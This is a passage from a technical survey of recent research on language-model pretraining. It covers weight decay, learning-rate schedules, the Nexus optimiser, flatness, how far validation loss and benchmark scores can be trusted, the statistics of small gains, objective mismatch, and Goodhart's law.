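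The fine-tuning settings don't seem to explain the effect. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo models from the shorter run with different learning rates, weight decays and batch sizes, producing 216 models. Stronger weight decay during pretraining consistently led to better results.

The rate at which weight decay erases old updates may explain why the best λ falls as training gets longer. An update's contribution to the weights shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) over 1/(learning rate × λ) steps. At OLMo's peak learning rate of 0.0004, that is 25,000 steps for λ = 0.1 and 2,500 for λ = 1.0. The short run lasted about 14,000 steps, so with the default λ = 0.1, much of the contribution from its earliest updates remained at the end. The long run lasted about 100,000 steps, so λ = 1.0 would have erased nearly all of the contribution from all but the most recent updates.

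Han and colleagues use the term plasticity for a model's ability to learn from further training, and they measure it by the score after fine-tuning. They offer three possible reasons why weight decay increases it:

- A linear classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's internal representations.
- The attention matrices had a lower rank, meaning that they used fewer independent directions. With λ = 1.0, the rank of the matrix that compares tokens fell by about half.
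- The gap between validation loss and training loss was smaller, a sign of less overfitting.

They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The effect of weight decay on the fine-tuned score is better established, because they changed weight decay deliberately.

### Training without learning-rate decay

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because smaller steps let the parameters settle, which reduces the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate constant after a short warm-up and compared this with three common schedules that ended at zero or at a tenth of the peak rate. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

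Each figure below is the constant-rate model's result minus the best result from any schedule with decay:

| Model and training | Validation loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
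| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

Perplexity was 5 to 14% higher, a much larger increase than with MiLe Loss, and benchmark scores before fine-tuning were lower as well. The gains after fine-tuning are small, and a difference of 0.3 points on its own could easily be noise. But the constant rate came first out of seven or eight schedules in all six comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the schedule made no difference.

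The higher validation loss is partly temporary. Yano and colleagues trained an 8B model at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate during mid-training, and it ended with the lowest loss. Models whose rate fell in both stages ended about 0.08 nats higher, though they also started mid-training at a tenth of the peak rate, so they probably learned less from the new data. The constant-rate model's higher loss after pretraining therefore came from final steps that were too large for the parameters to settle, not from learning less about text. Lowering the rate later could fix that.

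This makes perplexity at the end of pretraining a somewhat unfair comparison between a model that has settled and one that hasn't. The second model may settle partly during fine-tuning. That can't be the full explanation, because the 8B model still scored 2.5 points lower after fine-tuning when the learning rate was lowered in mid-training than when it was kept constant throughout.

### Nexus

A developer usually splits a large batch of text into several smaller ones, computes the gradient of each at the same parameters, and adds the gradients up. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead move a temporary copy of the model a small step after each small batch, so that they compute the next gradient at new parameters. After the last small batch, they give AdamW the copy's total movement in place of the gradient, and reset the copy.

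Suppose the first small batch is code and the second is mathematics. The second gradient depends on where the code batch moved the copy. Averaged over many batch orders, this dependence pushes the model towards parameters where gradients from different kinds of text point in similar directions. Maintaining the copy takes a little extra work, but the method needs no extra passes through the network.

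The reason for wanting similar gradients comes from an approximation for the loss on a new task:

loss on the task ≈ lowest loss nearby + ½ × distance² × curvature

Here the distance is from the pretrained parameters to the nearest optimum for the task. A flat model has low curvature, whereas Nexus tries to reduce this distance, which Chen and colleagues call closeness. Their theorem assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources, and the benefit it predicts shrinks in proportion to the number of sources. They say a large corpus often has more than 50 sources, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a large gain.

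The measured gains were large on some tests, however. GPQA below is a set of difficult science questions, and "other text" is a separate in-house corpus:

| | 1B, AdamW | 1B, Nexus | 3B, AdamW | 3B, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.826 | 1.826 | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Loss on other text | 1.433 | 1.428 | 1.302 | 1.290 |
| GSM8K | 18.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| MATH | 13.0 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
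| HumanEval | 19.0 | 19.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| MMLU | 32.1 | 33.5 | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| GPQA | 25.0 | 30.4 | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight tests | 21.9 | 23.6 | 37.1 | 40.3 |

GSM8K and MATH account for 2.9 of the 3.2 points gained at 3B, but at 1B GSM8K rose by only 2 points and MATH did not rise. All the mathematics and code scores are whole numbers, so these tests may have used as few as 100 questions each. Even then, the GSM8K gain would be well outside sampling error, because the Nexus model solved more than 95% of the problems that the AdamW model solved, plus many others. A second training run would show how much of the gain depends on the seed.

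The improvement did show up in cross-entropy, but mainly on text outside the validation set. For the 3B model, the average loss on the benchmarks fell by 0.032 nats and the loss on other text by 0.012, while validation loss fell by only 0.004. Nexus is therefore mainly an example of a validation set that doesn't reflect progress on other text. Muon, another optimiser, followed the more familiar pattern, lowering validation loss by 0.029 nats and raising average accuracy by 2.3 points.

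The benefit depends on the size of the copy's steps. When Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.10, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2% and validation loss rose slightly, from 1.598 to 1.602. At 0.40 the gradients were more similar than ever, but accuracy fell to 37.7% and the loss rose to 1.622. Similar gradients are evidently not enough to improve accuracy if the model predicts text less well.

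Strictly speaking, Nexus and weight decay both add a second aim to cross-entropy. Nexus's average update also favours similar gradients, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero regardless of the text. Only the learning-rate schedule leaves the objective unchanged. Since changing the schedule alone can raise perplexity and improve the fine-tuned model, a mismatch doesn't require a new objective.

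### Does flatness cause the gains?

Yano and colleagues attribute their result to flatness. In their 1B models, lowering the learning rate made the final model two to three times as sharp, and sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71). But with only seven schedules, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.09. The constant-rate model was the flattest and scored highest after fine-tuning, so it probably accounts for much of the correlation. A constant rate also changes things other than flatness, such as how much the last part of the training text affects the weights.

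*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* comes closer to a causal test. The paper tests large learning rates, a shorter period of learning-rate decay, and an optimiser called Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point with a higher loss and so steers the model away from sharp regions. In models of 20 to 150 million parameters, all three changes improved performance after further training, with up to 80% less forgetting of earlier abilities. A short phase of SAM also reduced forgetting by 31% when an existing 1B model was later trained on mathematics.

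This is good evidence that flatness, or something that comes with it, protects a model's old abilities during fine-tuning, but not that it helps the model learn new ones. Han and colleagues found that their more plastic models sometimes lost more of their earlier accuracy during fine-tuning, which is the opposite of the effect expected from flatness.

The trace's dependence on weight size is another reason to doubt that flatness explains the weight decay results. In a layer whose output the network rescales to a fixed size, halving all the weights leaves the predictions unchanged but quadruples that layer's contribution to the trace. Stronger decay makes weights smaller, so it could make a model look sharper while making it easier to fine-tune. Han and colleagues propose no role for flatness, and Chen and colleagues report that Nexus improved closeness without relying on flatter parameters.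 Flatness therefore plausibly explains part of the gain from a constant learning rate, but is unlikely to explain the gains from all three methods.

### Useful models near the pretrained one

Random changes to the weights can also improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many perturbations of the larger models raised accuracy on some task, often while lowering it on others. The share of perturbations that improve a task, called the solution density, grew with model size.

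A high solution density might make a model easier to fine-tune, because more of the nearby parameter settings are good. Density differs from flatness, because if a model were so flat that no small parameter change affected its predictions, no nearby model could do better on any task.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) relates the density to how wide a region of parameters produces a given behaviour. For each model, it reports a search that tried 300 perturbations, kept the best 20 and tested them on separate questions. On GSM8K, the search found improved versions of 12 of 18 models. Density rose with the width of the region, and no model had an improved version for any of the three behaviours with the narrowest regions.

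However, the gains may have little to do with the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then tried adding a random bias to the model's output scores while leaving its weights unchanged. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as perturbing all the weights. They conclude that the improvement can come from producing varied answers, selecting the best variants and letting them vote. A model that benefits from perturbation is therefore not necessarily in a better position for fine-tuning.

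### Choosing a checkpoint

If plasticity varies between optimiser settings, it may also vary between checkpoints of one run. *No Second Run* (2026), which presents a base model with 30 billion parameters, compares 13 checkpoints from the first part of pretraining before and after a short fine-tuning. The checkpoint at step 159,000 ranked first before fine-tuning, with an average score of 61.41, and third after it, with 66.22. The checkpoint at step 210,000 rose from sixth, with 60.76, to first, with 66.83. These differences are small enough that noise could explain some of the reordering.

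*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a larger reversal. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a checkpoint taken at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, much better than one taken at 4.9 trillion, and it also generalised better than the final model. More pretraining improved performance on the kind of task used in fine-tuning, but not on other kinds of reasoning.

Very small differences in loss are also a poor basis for choosing a training recipe. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares three combinations of learning rate and batch size, with validation losses of 2.4878, 2.4933 and 2.4958. One of the two recipes with higher loss did best on every benchmark shown, though which one varied by task. If all three were equally good, a higher-loss recipe would come first two times in three by chance, so this result is stronger evidence that small loss differences are a poor guide than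 that higher loss is an advantage.

Models with similar scores after fine-tuning can still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of one partly pretrained model, each on a different final stretch of 500 million tokens. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability. They diverged widely under the same preference training, and also under reinforcement learning.

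### Larger models and longer training

Yano and colleagues provide the best evidence that such an advantage can persist in larger models and longer training runs. Their gain was larger at 8B parameters than at 1B, and the 1B model kept a gain after 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the amount usually considered efficient for its size. The evidence for weight decay stops at 4B parameters, and its longest run used only 140 tokens per parameter. The largest model in the main Nexus comparison has 3B parameters.

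In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), Han and colleagues caution that for very large models trained for a long time, a markedly lower validation loss may matter more than extra plasticity. Their own results suggest the same, since the weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 when they trained the 1B model seven times as long. They leave open how the effect plays out in much larger models and whether plasticity can be measured with little compute, without fine-tuning every candidate.

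## How far validation loss and benchmark scores can each be trusted

Developers can't fine-tune and fully test every candidate model, so they choose training recipes using quicker measurements. Validation loss is quick to compute and has little random error. Benchmark scores measure something closer to what developers want to know, but they fluctuate much more. Loss is most useful for comparing candidates that differ widely, and least useful for choosing between models of the same size with nearly equal loss.

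### Loss across a wide range of models

Some of the best evidence that validation loss can be trusted comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on parts of one corpus. Some runs used each document once, some repeated the documents for up to 64 epochs, and others added up to 16 paraphrases per document, in styles such as questions or tables. Downstream results from all the runs fell on one curve when plotted against validation loss. Knowing a model's size or the source of its training tokens barely improved predictions of downstream results from validation loss.

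Half of this downstream evidence is loss, measured in bits per byte, on the reference answers to tests such as GSM8K and TriviaQA. Qin and colleagues used this measure because models this small answer almost no questions on those tests correctly. The other half is mean accuracy on five tests, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag. Every run minimised ordinary cross-entropy, with a learning rate and weight decay chosen for the lowest validation loss. The curve therefore supports using loss to compare data strategies, but it can't show what happens when a developer changes the token weights or accepts a higher loss to make a model easier to fine-tune.

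Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes a similar case for the largest models, arguing that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of text. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss on its private code was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.69) at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.14). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A small gap in loss isn't always negligible, since a difference of 0.02 represented almost a year of progress at the earlier rate.

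Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much of this progress perplexity doesn't capture. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, benchmark performance improved 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%).

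### Loss among similar models

Loss is a much weaker guide among models of one size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained 150-million-parameter models on the same 75 million tokens for many epochs. To reduce overfitting, they replaced some input tokens at random, trained on reversed text, or had the model predict tokens further ahead. The last column below leaves out COPA, a two-choice test about causes and effects:

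| Training | Validation loss | Mean accuracy, five tests | Mean without COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.000 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| Reversed text | 3.910 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| Tokens further ahead | 3.870 | 43.3 | 39.2 |
| Random and reversed | 3.884 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Random and further ahead | 3.909 | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| Reversed and further ahead | 3.824 | 42.1 | 38.9 |
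| All three, fewer random tokens | 3.792 | 42.9 | 39.1 |

All seven changes lowered the loss and raised mean accuracy, but the model with the highest accuracy had the fourth-lowest loss. The correlation between the models' rankings by loss and by accuracy is 0.59, and it falls to 0.38 if the ordinary model is left out.

The benchmarks may be less reliable here than the validation loss. Guessing would average 40% on these five tests, and the best model scores only 3.3 points higher. All the COPA scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test of 100 questions and a standard error of about 5 points. COPA accounts for 2 of the 2.3 points by which the top model beat the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues treat validation loss as the main result and accuracy only as supporting evidence.

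The narrow range of losses also weakens the correlation. Suppose that accuracy falls by 20 points for each nat of loss, and that everything else, including chance, adds scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. If s is the standard deviation of the loss among the models, the correlation between loss and accuracy has the size

20s / √((20s)² + 1)

| Models compared | s | Size of correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
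|---|---|---|---|
| Many sizes | 0.5 nats | 0.995 | 97% |
| One size | 0.02 nats | 0.37 | 62% |

The last column assumes normal distributions. Both rows have the same relation between loss and accuracy and the same scatter around it. The effect of loss is ten times the scatter among models of many sizes, but less than half the scatter among models of one size. According to Qin and colleagues' fitted formula, increasing model size from 14 million to 600 million parameters lowers the loss by about 1.3 nats, far more than most changes to the training objective do.

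Choosing the model with the lower loss can do worse than a coin toss, which random scatter alone would not explain. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, varying the pretraining objective, the mix of text and the filtering, then fine-tuned each on several tasks. Out of 1,225 pairs of models, the one with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning in only 33% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 38% for answering from retrieved documents and 35% for answering from memory.

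A result this far below 50% suggests that some of the changes improved perplexity but worsened fine-tuned performance, or the reverse. The most likely cause is the pretraining objective, because some versions were trained to fill in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. That would make a model worse at next-token prediction but not necessarily a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Comparing perplexity on the missing stretches identified the better model in 61 to 70% of pairs. The 1,225 pairs come from only 50 models, so these percentages are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

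In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) kept next-token prediction and changed only the text, training Llama-3-8B further on sentences in which synonyms or broader terms replaced some words. Models whose perplexity improved more also tended to gain more accuracy on seven tasks after fine-tuning, but the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.30 for two ways of choosing the replacements. Improvements in perplexity accounted for 14% and 9% of the variation in accuracy gains.

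Validation loss can still rank models well when they differ only in ordinary ways, as it did for Guo and colleagues' story models that varied only in size, learning rate and training time. It is most likely to rank models wrongly when the change being tested affects loss and the final task through different mechanisms.

### A one-point gain

The standard error of a model's accuracy a on n questions is √(a(1 − a)/n). Suppose a new loss raises accuracy from 60% to 61%. If the two models answered separate sets of n questions, the standard error of the difference would be about √2 times that of either model's accuracy.

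Normally, however, both models answer the same questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. A paired test uses only the questions on which exactly one model is right. Let b be the number that only the new model gets right, and c the number that only the old one does. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If exactly one model is right on 10% of the questions, a one-point gain on 1,000 questions means that b is 55 and c is 45. All figures below are in percentage points:

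| | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, one model | 1.55 | 0.49 |
| Standard error of the gain, separate questions | 2.19 | 0.69 |
| Standard error of the gain, paired | 1.00 | 0.32 |

With 1,000 questions, a one-point gain could easily be chance, with or without pairing. With 10,000, the gain is only 1.4 standard errors without pairing but 3.2 with it. The more often the models agree, the more pairing helps, and two models trained on the same text usually agree often. Pairing requires each model's result on every question, but many papers publish only averages.

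### Variation between checkpoints and seeds

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove the variation that comes from training itself. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured a 1-billion-parameter model at its last 30 checkpoints. Although training was almost finished, the model's highest and lowest accuracy on the harder ARC questions differed by 1.7 points. For 30 random values, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

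They also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting parameters and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Developers can therefore use the last checkpoints of one run to find out which benchmarks are noisy, without training extra models, although the two kinds of variation need not be equally large.

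Suppose the training seed adds a standard deviation of 0.4 points to each score. The difference between one run of each loss then has a standard deviation of 0.57 points from the seed alone. Even with 10,000 questions and a paired test, the total standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.65, so a one-point gain is no longer convincing. Three runs of each loss would reduce the standard error to about 0.46.

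A benchmark can have low sampling error but high training noise. Heineman and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, whose scores change a lot between checkpoints. This is another reason to doubt focal loss's lead over cross-entropy at 1.2 billion parameters in the MiLe Loss experiments, since most of that lead came from BoolQ.

"Signal and Noise: A Framework for Reducing Uncertainty in Language Model Evaluation" judges a benchmark by its signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, and the noise is the standard deviation over one model's last checkpoints, each divided by the average score. The paper tests how often two small models trained on different corpora rank in the same order as two 1B models trained on those corpora. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.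 Adding questions can make a benchmark worse if the new questions are poor. On MMLU, the best 16 subjects had a higher ratio than all 57 and ranked corpora more reliably.

In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) also found that scores fluctuated frequently during training, both overall and on individual questions. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints, or combining their predictions, made the results more stable. Heineman and colleagues instead averaged the scores of several checkpoints, which improved agreement between small and large models by 2.4 points on the average of 30 benchmarks.

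When accuracy is near chance, a real improvement can also be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. If k doubles from 2% to 4%, accuracy rises only from 26.5% to 28%, about one standard error on 1,000 questions. On tests where the model has to write a solution, a small model may score near zero. When Heineman and colleagues used the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, they ranked 46% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 51% on MATH, no better than chance.

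### Reporting the best of many runs

Trying several losses and reporting only the best one exaggerates the gain. Suppose ten new losses are all exactly as good as cross-entropy, and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 0.77 points above its true level on average, and the best of 20 about 0.93. If a paper reports only the best run, its loss will seem better than cross-entropy.

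Choosing the benchmarks after seeing the results can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues dropped five of their ten tests because those five did not distinguish their models. This may have been reasonable at such a small scale, and it needn't favour any particular method. But when scores are near chance, selecting tests this way keeps the ones on which the models happened to differ.

To correct for selection bias, a developer can retrain the winning recipe with a new seed, or choose the recipe on one set of benchmarks and report its scores on another, as with MiLe Loss and TriviaQA.

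### Loss on correct answers

A compromise between validation loss and accuracy is the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. Unlike general validation loss, it concerns the task, and unlike accuracy, it changes even when the model's choice stays the same. Heineman and colleagues measured it in bits per byte and repeated their comparison of 150M and 1B models. These are the shares of pairs ranked in the same order at both sizes:

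| Benchmark | Using accuracy | Using loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| TriviaQA | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The improvement is greatest where small models rarely produce a correct answer. But agreement here means that the same measure ranks both the small and the large models, so the right-hand column shows only that loss on correct answers gives consistent rankings and doesn't establish that it predicts accuracy. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's breakdown, most of the variation in this loss had no effect on multiple-choice accuracy, which is a reason for caution.

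Zeng and colleagues predicted results after fine-tuning best with a few-shot test, in which the prompt includes some solved examples. The score for answering from retrieved documents identified the better model in 70 to 77% of pairs, even for the other two kinds of task. A classifier that combined this score with four other measures was right 73 to 75% of the time on models it had not seen, and its errors were mostly between models that performed similarly.

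### Predictions along an expert's solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues extended this idea from short answers to whole solutions in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the next step of a good solution, so they had strong models write out their reasoning for each problem, then ran the candidate model over this text without having it generate any of its own. At every token they recorded ten measurements, such as the entropy of the prediction and whether the strong model's token was among the candidate's top five. They averaged each measurement with eight sets of token weights, which gave 80 possible proxies.

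One study ranked 18 reasoning models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult tests in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. It chose each proxy for performance using four of the tests and evaluated that proxy on the other two. The average rank correlation with actual performance was 0.81 for a combination of all 80 measures, 0.54 for a single measure and 0.36 for cross-entropy on web text.

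This comparison is somewhat unfair to cross-entropy. The models come from six families, whose tokenisers may differ, and training after pretraining often distorts a model's confidence. Patel and colleagues also chose the proxies using test results from 60% of the models and then evaluated them on all 18, which gave the proxies an advantage.

Their results also show that selecting the best of many measures makes it look more predictive than it is. When they chose the single best proxy using all six tests, its average correlation was 0.62. It fell to 0.54 when they chose without seeing the test they wanted to predict. For the best combination of three proxies, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

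The savings in compute are largest for choosing a pretraining corpus. Patel and colleagues compared 25 corpora using models of only 4 to 90 million parameters. The best proxy was how often the expert's token appeared in the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. It ranked more than 85% of corpus pairs in the same order as the 1B models' benchmark scores, using about 1/100,000 of the compute needed to train a 1B model. Ranking the corpora equally well by small models' benchmark accuracy took more than a tenth of the 1B model's compute, roughly 10,000 times as much as the proxy used.

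Patel and colleagues also tried to predict the final accuracy of a 7B model from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points with the proxies, 5.9 with cross-entropy and 5.5 with training compute alone. The proxies had the smallest error on only five of the ten. On ARC-Easy, cross-entropy was off by 0.1 points and the proxy by 4.9. No single proxy worked best everywhere, so a developer needs some benchmark results to choose one.

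### The origin of objective mismatch

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning had already studied what happens when a good predictor is used for another purpose. Lambert and colleagues, who named the problem objective mismatch, stressed that training the predictor and choosing the actions are separate optimisations. Training the predictor maximises the likelihood of the observed next states and ignores the reward.

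Their clearest experiment used a simulated cart that balances a pole. They began with a predictor that led to a reward of 176, then searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing only about 1% of the predictor's parameters cut the reward to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood. The altered predictor made almost the same forecasts along the successful path, but a small error at one moment changed what the controller did next.

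Such a search doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a predictor this bad. But Lambert and colleagues also trained 1,000 predictors for the cart in the usual way, and the link between likelihood and reward weakened as the test data extended beyond the situations an expert controller encounters. A task that involves only a few states doesn't require accuracy everywhere, and an average over all states can hide errors in the few that matter.

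In a cart-control experiment, researchers tried to reduce the mismatch by weighting the training data, as several language-model losses do. A data point counted for less the further it lay from an expert's path. This improved control when there was little data, but training only on points very close to the path made control worse, because the predictor then failed when the cart strayed. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, much as Rho-1 relied on a reference model trained on text similar to the tests.

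Planning can make a small prediction error much more harmful. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that a controller may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate predictor is wrong, because the reward looks high there. It may also avoid the states where a poor predictor is wrong. They therefore train the predictor and the controller on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey this and other kinds of solution in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

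In a multiple-choice test, the model only ranks a few fixed answers and doesn't search among possible outputs. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling do search, so they are closer to the original problem.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

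The **regressional** problem is that a high score reflects both real quality and luck, so the winner of a comparison is usually not as good as its score. If true gains among candidate losses average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.65 points, the expected true gain is only 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.65²) ≈ 0.37 times the measured gain.

**Extremal.** A relation that holds for ordinary values can fail at extreme ones, as it did with Gao's strictest data filters.

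Two quantities can move together because they share a cause, so changing one directly may not affect the other. More training improves both perplexity and accuracy, but refitting a model's temperature can lower perplexity without changing which token the model ranks first.

In the adversarial case, people may exploit the measure for their own goals. If AI developers agreed to limit perplexity, as Pachocki proposes, they could still use reinforcement learning to make models more capable. Kaplan raises this objection and warns that reinforcement learning might be a more dangerous path.

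In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising a proxy too strongly. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies. The proxies' ratings kept rising, while the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

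When they took the best of n sampled answers, the true gain followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared completely at twice that distance. Larger proxy models allowed more optimisation before the true rating fell.

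### When the benchmark is itself a proxy

A benchmark is also only a proxy for usefulness on tasks people care about. The regressional effect applies whenever someone chooses a model or training loss by its benchmark score, even when the comparison is honest. The causal problem arises when a change raises the score through something specific to the benchmark, such as training text whose word frequencies match those of the test questions.

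The reward-model results apply less directly. Choosing the best of n samples gives a divergence of at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 2.05 for n = 20 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. By analogy, a researcher who compares 20 training runs optimizes only weakly for the benchmark, and luck is a greater concern than a collapse in real quality. The optimization is stronger when many research groups select methods on the same tests for years, or when a developer trains directly on rewards that resemble a test.

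Better statistics can fix only the regressional problem. With enough questions and seeds, a developer can be sure that a loss really improves a benchmark score, but not that the improvement extends to other tasks. Testing that requires benchmarks that the developer didn't use to choose the loss and that differ from the ones used, like the four that Kim and colleagues set aside in their study of word overlap.
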